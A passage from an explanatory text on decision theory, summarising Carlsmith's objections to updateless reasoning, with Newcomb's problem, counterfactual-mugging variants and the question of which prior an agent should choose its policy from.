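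Carlsmith doesn't think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection. He points out that a common argument for two-boxing relies on the same principle, since it imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box, knows both payoffs, and advises taking both boxes. People who take one box against the friend's advice have already gone some way towards ignoring what they could know. He also suspects that part of the dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and that an agent who can commit herself in advance should do so. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the payment itself rational.

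The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly suggests treating such choices as something like cooperation with one's past self and not as part of a theory of rational choice. This seems natural for Nesov's coin, because the agent would have wanted to commit herself before the toss. It is much less natural for Benja's version with Alpha Centauri, because her past self always knew the star system's colour and would have had no reason to ask for her cooperation.

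Carlsmith's greater concern is that advice to follow the policy one would have chosen from some earlier state of knowledge is incomplete until someone specifies which state. In the example with pi, the agent has to forget the digit but remember that Omega makes such offers, and there may never have been a time when she knew about the offers but not the digit. Going back to her childhood would mean choosing while knowing much less, and perhaps while holding a religion she has since rejected. Going back further, she would have to imagine a mind that knows nothing about the world, and it is unclear what probabilities such a mind should have or whether it should even know arithmetic.

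The choice of starting probabilities matters because an agent who is willing to give up guaranteed gains no longer has a simple check on bad policies. If these probabilities are strange enough, she could sacrifice something valuable for the sake of worlds that were never likely or even possible. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will do badly if she expects to meet Omega, but she doesn't have to decide which parts of her knowledge to ignore.
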